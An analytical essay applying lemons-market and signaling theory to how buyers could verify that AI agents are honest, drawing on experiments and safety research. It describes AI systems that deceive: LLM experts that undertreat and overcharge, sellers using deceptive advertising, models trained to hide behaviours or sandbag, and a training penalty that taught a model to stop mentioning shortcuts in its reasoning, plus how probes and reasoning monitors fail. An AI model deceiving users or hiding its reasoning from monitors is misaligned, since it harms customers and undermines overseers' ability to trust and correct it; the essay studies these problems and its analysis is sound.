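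Kessler (2001), in *Revisiting the Lemons Market*, finds that a market can work better or worse when more sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, depending partly on how much there is to gain from trade. According to Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, when sellers are better informed, buyers are warier, but sellers also change how much they offer, so trade can rise or fall. Making the same information public improves trade as long as demand falls when the price rises. So a developer that gets better at detecting deception in its own models could give customers more reason to distrust it if it keeps the results private, but not if it publishes them.

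A seller's ignorance may also fail to help if buyers can't be sure of it. *Information Uncertainty* (Janssen and Roy, 2023) describes markets in which worthwhile trades can fail even when nobody is informed, because traders don't know whether the other side is. A vendor that tells a customer "our tests found nothing" may be telling the truth, but a vendor hiding a bad result would say the same.

### One model behind many vendors

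Copies of an AI model share the same defects, unlike Akerlof's cars, which each have their own. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that some agent companies train their own models while others customise models from elsewhere, and that a few firms dominate the supply of those models. If all 1,000 payment-agent vendors used the same model, a 5% risk of deception could mean a 5% chance that all of the agents were deceptive. The average loss would be the same as before, but either all 1,000 buyers would suffer losses or none would.

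Sharing a model also weakens the lemons problem. One audit can serve all the model's users, so a $10,000 audit costs $10 per contract across 1,000 contracts and one cent across a million. The developer also has more reason to invest in quality. Akerlof observes that when buyers judge a whole group by its average, most of the reward for one seller's good quality goes to the rest of the group. A developer that supplies the whole group keeps that reward, if buyers eventually find out how its model behaves.

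The last condition is hard to meet. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) that an agent can do many jobs at once because providers can copy it. This quickly produces a long track record, which would expose an unreliable agent. But a deceptive agent that misbehaves only when nobody can check could have a record as long and spotless as an honest agent's.

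### Changing the model after the sale

Unlike a used-car seller, an AI provider can change the product after the sale by replacing the model behind an unchanged name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to do this secretly, including serving a compressed version of the advertised model and sending a random share of requests to another model. A provider that sends one request in five to a model costing half as much saves a tenth of its model costs, and 80% of the answers still come from the model the customer paid for. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies small substitutions like this as the hard case for an auditor who sees only the answers.

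A complete replacement of the model is easier to detect than a small change to it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports tests in which the audit's estimate of substitution was 0.53 when the provider swapped the base model, and 0.04 when the provider only slightly changed how randomly the same model chose its words. An audit like this identifies the model but doesn't establish whether the model is honest.

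*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) distinguishes adverse selection from moral hazard, in which an agent hides what it does after the deal. A provider that secretly swaps the model after the sale is a case of moral hazard. The provider knows about the swap, so it is again the informed seller that Akerlof's argument needs. Swapping also makes evidence of honesty go out of date sooner, because a test in January is not evidence about a different model in June. A provider that keeps serving the model its customers tested has higher costs than one that quietly switches, and can't charge more unless customers can tell the difference.

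### Too little honesty, with nobody leaving

A market can also fail while every vendor stays in business. Suppose any vendor can serve the payment contract for $60, with a 6% chance that its agent is deceptive. The vendor can reduce that chance to 2% by spending another $15 on training and monitoring. With the same gains and losses as before, the average agent is worth $70 to a buyer without the extra care and $90 with it. The extra care adds $20 in value and costs $15, so every vendor should take it.

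Buyers can't see which vendors took care. A vendor that skips the care saves $15 and charges the same price, so they all skip it. Trade continues at some price between $60 and $70, and each contract creates $10 of value when it could have created $15. This is the collapse in investment that Mittal describes, except that vendors stay in the market. It seems to describe AI developers better than Akerlof's original story, because it doesn't require any developer to know whether its model is deceptive.

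Developers may underinvest in safety even when everyone can see how much they spend. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety before negotiating its fees, and its customers keep some of the benefit, so it may invest less than is best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model covers ordinary accidents that more training data makes rarer, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot. It excludes catastrophic risks, and more data may not reduce deception in the same way.

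The incentive to invest is even weaker when the harm falls on someone else. For example, a payment agent might hide late or missing payments that mainly hurt suppliers. Suppose a deceptive agent gives its buyer the usual $100 of service but does $500 of harm. A buyer who bears all of that harm loses a net $400, as before. If 5% of agents are deceptive, the buyer's limit depends on who bears the harm.

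| Share of the harm that falls on the buyer | Most a buyer will pay | What honest vendors do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $75 | Leave |
| 80% | $80 | Break even |
| 50% | $87.50 | Stay |
| 0% | $100 | Stay |

If suppliers bear all the harm, buyers stop caring about deception, so honest vendors can charge the full $100 and nobody leaves. This removes the lemons problem, but trade continues when it should stop, because 1,000 contracts still destroy $4,000 more value than they create, for the same reason as before.

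The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A well-hidden deception is hard to trace almost by definition. Telling buyers more about their agents would do little to strengthen suppliers' incentive to invest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that disclosure can't restore the incentive where outsiders bear large harms and quality is deeply hidden, and that liability rules must do so instead.

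In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. The chance of an economy-wide loss rises with the total capacity diverted. Each investor allows for that loss but treats its probability as fixed, since one firm's agents barely affect it. In the basic version of the model, firms therefore install too much AI capacity. This failure doesn't depend on hidden goals, because the owners know what their agents are trying to maximise but can't control how they use the capacity. If one controller directs the agents of many firms, it takes more account of the shared risk, but it also gains from holding down wages, and diversion can rise or fall.

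Pinter's owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. They don't necessarily buy too little of it, because if all firms verified more, they would produce more and bid up wages, which would reduce the profit from useful AI work and weaken the agents' incentive to do it. Still, moving a little money from extra AI capacity into verification makes people better off in the model. By that reasoning, developers and their customers could pay for more proof of honesty by buying slightly less AI.

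## Do buyers of AI behave as the lemons model predicts?

In the lemons model, buyers become less willing to buy when bad products are common, so good sellers leave. If buyers could tell good products from bad, both the buyers and the good sellers would return. Several experiments have tested how buyers of AI respond. It is harder to test whether good sellers leave, and most of the experiments prevent this by fixing prices or keeping every seller in the market.

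### Choosing from a pool of good and bad systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents. Participants learned straight away whether each answer was right, but the pool of systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

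Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's test accuracy, which was enough to identify two-thirds of the bad systems. The other bad systems did well in tests, but their poor training data made them unreliable in use. A smaller group saw both the accuracy and the quality of the training data. Nine of their ten systems were bad, and they could identify the one good system with certainty.

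The researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own, which earns 16.5 coins per decision. With six bad systems and no labels, a randomly chosen system earns

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins,

or 3 fewer. Someone who uses the accuracy labels chooses among four good systems and two disguised bad ones, and earns 19.5 coins on average, or 3 more. A typical participant who wanted to earn as much as possible would therefore never delegate without labels and always delegate with them. The same calculation gives the other expected gains below.

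| Bad systems in the pool | Expected gain per delegated decision, no labels | Expected gain, accuracy labels | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | +3.75 | +7.7 | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | −3 | +3 | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | −9.75 | −6.4 | 33% |

The last column combines people with and without labels, because their delegation rates did not differ significantly.

People responded in the direction the model predicts, but far too weakly. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback barely changed these beliefs. A seller of a good system would therefore lose customers to unjustified suspicion in the market with the fewest bad systems, and would keep some in the market with the most because buyers underestimated the risk.

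The labels did affect which systems people chose. Without them, people picked bad systems about as often as they would by chance. With labels, the odds of picking a bad system fell by about 91% when three systems were bad, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. Earnings per ten decisions rose by 36 and 24 coins in the first two cases, but the 8-coin rise in the third was not statistically significant. Labels therefore moved business from bad systems to good ones without increasing overall use of AI. A vendor that pays for a label like this might win customers from worse rivals, but the label probably wouldn't bring in people who weren't using AI.

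Participants with full information should have delegated every decision unless they expected to be more than 90% accurate themselves. They delegated only about 58% of decisions, which lost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but did not test them.

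With nine bad systems in the pool, full information raised delegation from 33% to 58%. Because quality was fully known, hidden quality can't explain the remaining 42 percentage points. If the same is true of real AI products, honest vendors would not recover all the use they lose, however well they proved their honesty. That possibility complicates any estimate of the verification burden.

Prices were fixed in this experiment and sellers could not leave, so it tests how buyers respond to lemons but not whether the market collapses. The bad systems were inaccurate rather than deceptive, and buyers saw their mistakes immediately. Buyers who learned so little from immediate feedback would probably learn even less about an agent that hides its mistakes.

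### Human customers and AI experts

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* reports credence-goods experiments in which four experts competed for four customers and could set their own prices. Each customer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer, and a customer who went to no expert kept 1.6. Experts and customers met only once, so experts had no reputation to protect.

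The AI experts were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to earn as much as possible for their owners. With no rules about treatment or billing, 66% of customers approached a human expert but only 44% to 50% approached an AI expert. The extra caution was justified, because the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price, whereas only 15% to 20% of human experts chose to overcharge. People avoided the AI only when they had to rely on its honesty. When experts were liable for fixing the problem, 77% to 78% of customers took part whether the expert was human or AI.

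Customers were still not cautious enough. Four customers who all stayed away would have kept 6.4 points in total, but those facing AI experts with no rules ended up with between −0.8 and 3.6, depending on what data the AI had seen. The AI experts earned 5.2 to 10 points per group, compared with 3.2 for human experts, so dishonesty was profitable even though it drove some customers away.

One version of the AI received records of 300 choices by human customers. In a market where customers could verify which treatment they got, it raised its price for the expensive treatment from 7 to 8 points. This made its profit the same on both treatments, so it had no financial reason to give the wrong one. Customers seem to have taken this as a sign of honesty. 67% approached it, about the same share as approached human experts and significantly more than approached the AI without the records. But it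 gave every customer the cheap treatment, regardless of which one they needed.

### Online shops with AI sellers

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on fraudulent selling with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. AI sellers could advertise better goods than they supplied. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sellers turned to deceptive advertising when only their reputation was at stake, and did so less when they could back a claim with money they would lose if it proved false.

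Buyers bought more when sellers staked something on their claims. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper that Lei and colleagues attribute to the same team, seems to describe the same experiment, with 250 users and 5,208 rounds. It estimates that a staked claim had nearly twice the effect on sales that a seller's reputation had (regression coefficients of 0.31 and 0.16). Staked claims also brought forward a product's first sale by nearly half the length of the experiment. This fits the lemons model well, since a stake gives buyers a reason to believe the seller.

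The effect on honest sellers is less clear. The working paper reports no effect on their sales or profits, while Lei and colleagues write that the experiment raised honest sellers' profits. If honest sellers gain nothing from staked claims, they have little reason to set money aside for them.

### When agents buy from agents

If AI agents do the buying, whether the lemons model holds depends on how they respond to the risk of being cheated. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers, on a platform that fixed the prices. A seller who described the product honestly made $4 on a good one and $1 on a poor one. Passing off a poor product as good made the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4.

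Lying was the most profitable choice on any single sale, but when only reputation restrained sellers, about 13% of sales were deceptive (46 of 357). When sellers could stake money on their claims, 3% were deceptive (14 of 462). As the model predicts, trade grew as deception became rarer. Total sales rose by 29%, sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

These figures are averages over only five runs per condition and seem sensitive to the set-up. In another set of runs, where sellers could message one another and came under financial pressure, there were only 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run under reputation alone. During a simulated price war, staking made little difference, with 8 deceptive sales compared with 10.

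Buyers in this market also discovered a product's true quality after paying. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants can invent product features and the platform never learns which claims are true. This setting is closer to the problem of a deceptive agent, but the model assumes that buyers prefer whichever listing advertises the most desirable features, so it can't be used to test whether they would become suspicious.

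In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the credence-goods market with GPT-5.1 as both experts and customers. When the agents met only once and no liability rule applied, most versions of the market had no trade. In a 16-round version, customers at first avoided experts told to maximise their own earnings. Prices then fell, and almost every customer was buying by round four, although the experts still intended to undertreat nearly everyone with a big problem.

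The four customers together earned 55 points over the 16 rounds when they could recognise individual experts and 160 when they could not, although recognition should have helped them avoid the cheats. They would have earned 102 by staying away from the experts. When the experts had no stated objective, recognition raised the total from 103 to 184. Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI customers responded to how low prices were and not to the incentives those prices gave experts.

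This market failed differently from Akerlof's because customers didn't leave. The expensive treatment cost 6 points to provide, but its price fell to about 4 to 6 points, so an honest expert would at best have broken even on a customer with a big problem. Dishonest experts could undercut honest ones for as long as customers kept buying.

Buyers can also fail to notice quality even when they can see the results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, neither of which led to real exchanges, each person had an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

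Participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, with 4 being fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of these two markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. These agents differed in skill and none was trying to hide anything, whereas customers of a deceptive agent would have less evidence to judge it by.

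### Why AI sales can grow anyway

Outside the laboratory, buyers do not seem to be leaving the market. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meanwhile, developers' own tests still left doubts about how their models behave when unobserved.

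Growth on this scale shows that hidden quality does not always make AI markets collapse, but it doesn't refute the lemons model. In that model, honest vendors leave only when the most that buyers will pay for an average system falls below an honest vendor's costs. The market could keep growing for several reasons, and who pays to prove that a system is not deceptive depends on which of them is true.

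A buyer may lose little from a deceptive system. If a person checks everything the system writes, deception might cost the buyer $20 instead of the $400 in the worked example. With the other numbers unchanged, honest vendors could stay in business until one vendor in six was deceptive. Much of today's use may be like this, although the customer also pays for the checking.

Buyers may also underestimate the risk, as people in the first experiment did when bad systems were common. If 5% of payment agents are deceptive but buyers believe only 1% are, they will pay up to $95 for a contract worth $75 on average. Honest vendors then do well, and buyers lose an average of up to $20 per contract without knowing why.

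Or the harm may fall on someone else, in which case even well-informed buyers have little reason to hold back. A dispute about Chinese AI models may be an example. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs said companies chose the models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and work well. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

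If the chairs are right, the companies keep the savings while the country bears part of the risk. But the companies may have judged the risk small. A firm can run a downloaded model on its own computers and retrain it, which removes some of the dangers of relying on a distant provider. The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, so their report is not a neutral estimate of the danger.

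Sales figures alone can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be whether adoption is slower where the buyer bears the loss, or whether customers leave when a developer publishes a bad test result.

### Would buyers pay more for proof?

An honest vendor can pass on the cost of verification only if buyers will pay more for a verified system. None of these experiments measures that premium. Erlei, Cau and colleagues fixed the price, as did Lei and colleagues. The working paper on staked claims estimates how those claims affect sales. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar agent, but they were asked about a convenient service, not a verified one.

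Market prices don't show a premium for verification either. A closed American model may cost more than an open Chinese one, but the two also differ in ability, support and where they run. Measuring the premium would require prices for otherwise similar systems with and without verification.

Another part of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* reports the closest thing to a premium. Human experts could hand their work to an AI and choose its objective. A selfish AI charged 3 points for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one. An AI told to maximise the combined earnings of expert and customer charged 4 and 8. When the objectives were hidden and no rules applied, 53% of customers chose a selfish AI and 20% chose one that maximised combined earnings. When customers could see the objectives, 11% chose a selfish AI and 58% chose one that maximised combined earnings.

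The selfish AI always charged 5 points and solved half of the problems, so customers could expect to gain nothing. The other AI solved every problem and, if it billed honestly, charged 6 points on average, which left customers an average gain of 4 points. Customers therefore accepted a price about 1 point higher for treatment worth 5 points more.

This result is encouraging for honest vendors, but the experimenters guaranteed that the disclosed objectives were real. A customer choosing a payment agent has only the vendor's word, or the word of someone the vendor has paid. The experts also had little reason to disclose their AI's objective, because they earned 1.9 points each when every AI was selfish and its objective was hidden, and 1.5 when they could choose the objective and customers could see it.

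## Which signals a deceptive system finds hard to fake

Buyers can't rely on a vendor's word, because a deceptive vendor would describe its agent just as an honest vendor would. To convince buyers, an honest vendor has to do something that a deceptive vendor can't do or wouldn't find worthwhile.

### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modeled employers who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. Employers can see some things that applicants can't change, such as age, which Spence calls indices, and others that applicants can change at a cost, such as education, which he calls signals. A signal can separate good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. If it cost everyone the same, applicants facing the same wage offers would all choose the same amount of it. For payment agents, this means a signal has to cost deceptive vendors more than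 honest ones.

Spence's example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit each and the other 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education is at least *k*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − *k* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − *k*/2 is more than 1. Any *k* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education adds nothing to anyone's output in this example.

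The more productive workers pay for the separation. They each spend more than 0.5 on education, so they keep less than 1.5. If the groups were equally large and nobody could signal, employers would pay every worker the average of 1.5, and both groups would be better off. But no single worker can gain by giving up the signal. Honest payment-agent vendors, by contrast, can be better off with even an expensive signal than with none, because without one buyers offer them at most $75, which is below their $80 cost.

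### The price of a credential

Mittal applies the same reasoning to AI agents that hire one another. Let *g* be the extra income a provider earns when callers believe it is reliable rather than unreliable. A credential costs a reliable provider *c*<sub>H</sub>, and an unreliable provider has to spend *c* more than that to get it. By Mittal's Theorem 2, a separating equilibrium exists if and only if

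*c*<sub>H</sub> ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *c*<sub>H</sub>.

Under the first inequality, the credential is worth its cost to a reliable provider. Under the second, it is not worth faking for an unreliable provider, because that provider's total cost, *c*<sub>H</sub> + *c*, is more than *g*. The simpler condition given earlier, *c* > *g*, is the special case in which reliable providers get the credential for free.

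Suppose *g*, the premium for reliability, is $20. If the credential costs a reliable provider $5, faking it has to cost over $15 more than that. If it costs a reliable provider $18, any difference over $2 is enough. An expensive credential is therefore easier to protect from fakes, but it leaves the reliable provider only $2 of the premium. Mittal also shows that a provider will pay to become reliable only if this costs no more than *g* − *c*<sub>H</sub>, so a credential that uses up most of the premium also removes most of the reason to be reliable.

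The theorem requires tasks that a reliable provider can pass more cheaply than an unreliable one. Mittal acknowledges that without such tasks, better protocols may not be able to fix the lemons problem. This limitation is serious here because a deceptive agent has the skill to pass. The theorem also assumes that both types gain equally from the credential and that anyone who pays the cost gets it. Neither assumption holds for payment agents, since deceptive vendors have lower costs and tests sometimes give wrong results.

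### What a test fee can do

Suppose a vendor pays a fee to have its agent tested and, if the agent passes, sells it for $100. An honest vendor earns $20 on a sale and a deceptive one earns $40. As in the month of test invoices, honest agents pass 90% of the time and deceptive agents 20%. An honest vendor can expect 0.9 × $20 = $18 from taking the test, so it will pay any fee below $18. A deceptive vendor can expect 0.2 × $40 = $8, so it stays away if the fee is above $8. Any fee between $8 and $18 therefore keeps deceptive vendors out while honest ones still take the test.

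Both types of vendor pay the same fee per test, but the fee still meets Spence's condition because a deceptive vendor would have to pay it more times for each contract won. At $10 a test, an honest vendor would spend about $11 per contract, while a deceptive vendor would spend $50.

At that fee, an honest vendor keeps $8 of its $20 on average. It loses $10 to fees and $2 to false rejections, even though no deceptive vendors are left. Together, the 950 honest vendors lose $11,400 of the $19,000 they could have earned, the same amount as before. Buyers can't save this money by dropping the test, because the deceptive vendors would come back.

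The fee has to be this high even if the test is cheap to run. If a test cost $1 to run and vendors paid only $1, every deceptive vendor would take it in the hope of passing. Most of the fee is there to deter them, and a deposit refunded to vendors that pass could deter them just as well while costing honest vendors less.

| Deceptive agents that pass | Fees that keep deceptive vendors out | Most an honest vendor can keep |
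|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8 to $18 | $10 |
| 30% | $12 to $18 | $6 |
| 40% | $16 to $18 | $2 |
| 45% or more | None | Nothing |

A deceptive vendor earns twice as much per sale as an honest one, so a test fee can deter deceptive vendors without deterring honest ones only if honest agents pass more than twice as often as deceptive agents. Once deceptive agents pass 45% of the time, their vendors expect to earn at least $18 from taking the test, and any fee high enough to deter them also deters honest vendors.

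A fee deters only vendors that expect to fail. If no vendor knew whether its agent was deceptive, all 1,000 would apply, and 10 deceptive agents would get through. Buyers would then pay at most about $94, which leaves an honest vendor less than $3 on average after a $10 fee. Vendors could learn more by running a similar test in private, but they could also use it to retrain an agent until it passed, which would make the real test less informative.

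### Statements and test scores

The model doesn't pay the fee, so the fee can't directly give it a reason to be honest. When the evidence comes from the model itself, how hard it is to fake depends on what abilities the model would need, or what it would have to give up, to look honest.

A deceptive system can easily say "I am honest". For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models that each have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing academic citations or doing badly on maths questions asked in English. The models discuss the behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked. The research organisation FAR.AI trained another model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. According to FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the model convincingly denies having this goal unless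 the questioner supplies a password.

Even a model's sincere denial that it has bad goals may be weak evidence. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them.

Spence notes that the same characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a high test score is hard to fake as evidence of skill, but much easier to fake as evidence of honesty if the agent can recognise the test.

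A model can also fake a low score, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters when a developer cites a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Cooney and colleagues trained one type of model that does badly at maths in English but performs normally in any other language, so a tester who used only English would underestimate its maths ability.

### Conduct in long use

A long record of real work is harder to fake than a test because the customer can decide afterwards what to check. Suppose the customer picks a random tenth of the agent's payments at the end of the month and compares them with the suppliers' records. The agent can't behave well only on the payments that will be checked, because nobody has chosen them yet.

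| Payments misdirected in the month | Chance that the check misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

An agent that often steals small amounts will probably be caught within a month, but one that waits for a single very large payment will probably escape, and until then its record will look the same as an honest agent's. So a long record is good evidence against frequent misconduct but weak evidence against rare misconduct with large stakes.

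Mittal's analysis of repeated dealings leads to a similar conclusion. If each period brings a chance *p* of detecting an overclaim, and providers value the next period's income at a fraction δ of this period's, then getting caught costs an overclaiming provider roughly

δ*pg*/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, the expected loss is 9*pg*. A 20% chance of detection makes it 1.8*g*, more than the gain from overclaiming once, but a 5% chance makes it 0.45*g*, which is not enough on its own. If the misconduct leaves no trace, *p* is zero and even a very long record adds nothing. The provider must also keep the same identity, or it could drop a bad record by changing its name.

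Developers consider this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes "post-deployment continuity" in its discussion of whether deception could have distorted the company's picture of its models. An honest vendor mainly needs time to build a track record. A new vendor may struggle to build one if customers won't hand over real payments until it has a record.

### Written reasoning

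Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model needs this text to plan a deception, someone can read the plan there. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* studied this using reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A monitoring model that read the reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger reasoning model, so the monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches.

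An honest system can easily provide this evidence, but training can make it unreliable. In a small Google training run, separate from the company's products, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

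Features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The model had not become better behaved, though anyone who counted only suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although each condition was run only once. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

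A model's written reasoning may show no sign of deception because the model is not deceptive, or because training taught it to leave such signs out. A buyer can't tell which from the text alone, and so needs to know how the developer trained the model. For that, the buyer has to rely on the developer's word or on someone who can inspect the training records.

Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. FAR.AI cites recent work in which models struggled to hide their reasoning on hard problems, presumably because they needed the text to solve them. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence against an elaborate fraud than against a simple lie about whether two amounts match.

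Future models may depend less on written reasoning. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. OpenAI has also warned that models' reasoning about oversight may not stay readable in what they write.

### Probes of internal activity

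A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers usually set the weights using examples of honest and dishonest replies, so that a high score suggests a lie. Running a probe costs almost nothing, but it requires access to the model's activations, which most customers don't have. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses lie detection as one of its case studies of what an auditor needs.

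FAR.AI argues that activations should be hard to fake. A model that deceives strategically has to keep track of the truth to tell a consistent false story, so some trace of the truth should exist inside it. A probe also has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it checks, as a monitor that is itself a model might. FAR.AI trained a model that gave accurate safety verdicts on most transcripts but excused its own dangerous answers about bioweapons. In Spence's terms, activations would be closer to an index than to a signal, because the model could not easily change them.

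Activations are hard to fake only as long as training doesn't target them. FAR.AI accepts that they can change readily if a developer optimises against them directly. It expects ordinary reinforcement learning to have less effect, because that puts more pressure on outputs than on activations, and because suppressing what a model represents internally tends to make it less capable. In its experiments, models showed surprisingly little tendency to evade probes during such training. But a developer that trained its model to get good probe scores could spoil this evidence, much as the penalty spoiled the written reasoning in Google's run.

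Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for a flag, and the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. If a payment agent's certificate depended on a single probe reading, that drop would raise the lowest fee that deters deceptive vendors from $1.60 to about $10.70.

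The lies in that research were prompted, meaning that the model's instructions or the situation they described led it to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with those of their 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. For the prompted lies, they gave 31 open models trivia questions with prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5.

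Three of their four detectors used activations or the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers, and had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained liars, the medians fell to 0.50 and 0.52 for two of these detectors and to 0.65 for the third, a new probe that Cooney and colleagues designed. The fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82. That score is partly an artefact, because the team had used written reasoning to confirm that its models were lying.

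In the fee example, if a detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often, no fee will deter deceptive vendors unless the detector's balanced accuracy is above two-thirds. The results on prompted lies are well above that threshold, but even the best probe is just below it on the trained liars. A buyer should worry more about the trained liars, since a deceptive payment agent would probably have learned to deceive in training and not from its prompt.

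A deeper problem with testing lie detectors is that a model's false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so researchers need independent evidence of what it believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly denied. But confirming a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method already detects, and their results leave out all other lies.

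### Honest answers that look like lies

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe can mistake honesty for deception. The study used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. Its hardest set includes replies in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier checks showed that they know it. On this set, one standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored an AUROC of 0.12, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

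The team tried to improve on this by having models play honest and deceptive characters and comparing their average activations. One version, built from characters that pretend not to know things, flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not it was true, so it was mostly detecting the wording. Such a check might flag a payment agent that truthfully reported it could not match an invoice and miss one that confidently invented a match.

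To remove the effect of wording, the team put the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then compared the activations. The resulting probe could tell lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth.

They also measured how many lies six detectors caught at thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each set. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. In the fee example, honest agents would then pass 99% of the time and deceptive agents at least 53%. Honest vendors would pay up to $19.80 for the test, but only a fee above $21 would deter deceptive ones. These figures are for a verdict based on one reply. Testing more replies would help if the detector's mistakes were independent, but a detector that reacts to wording will repeat the same mistake.

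Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest agent that writes 1,000 replies will set off about ten alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. If customers cancel the contract after the first alarm, they will eventually drop almost every honest agent.

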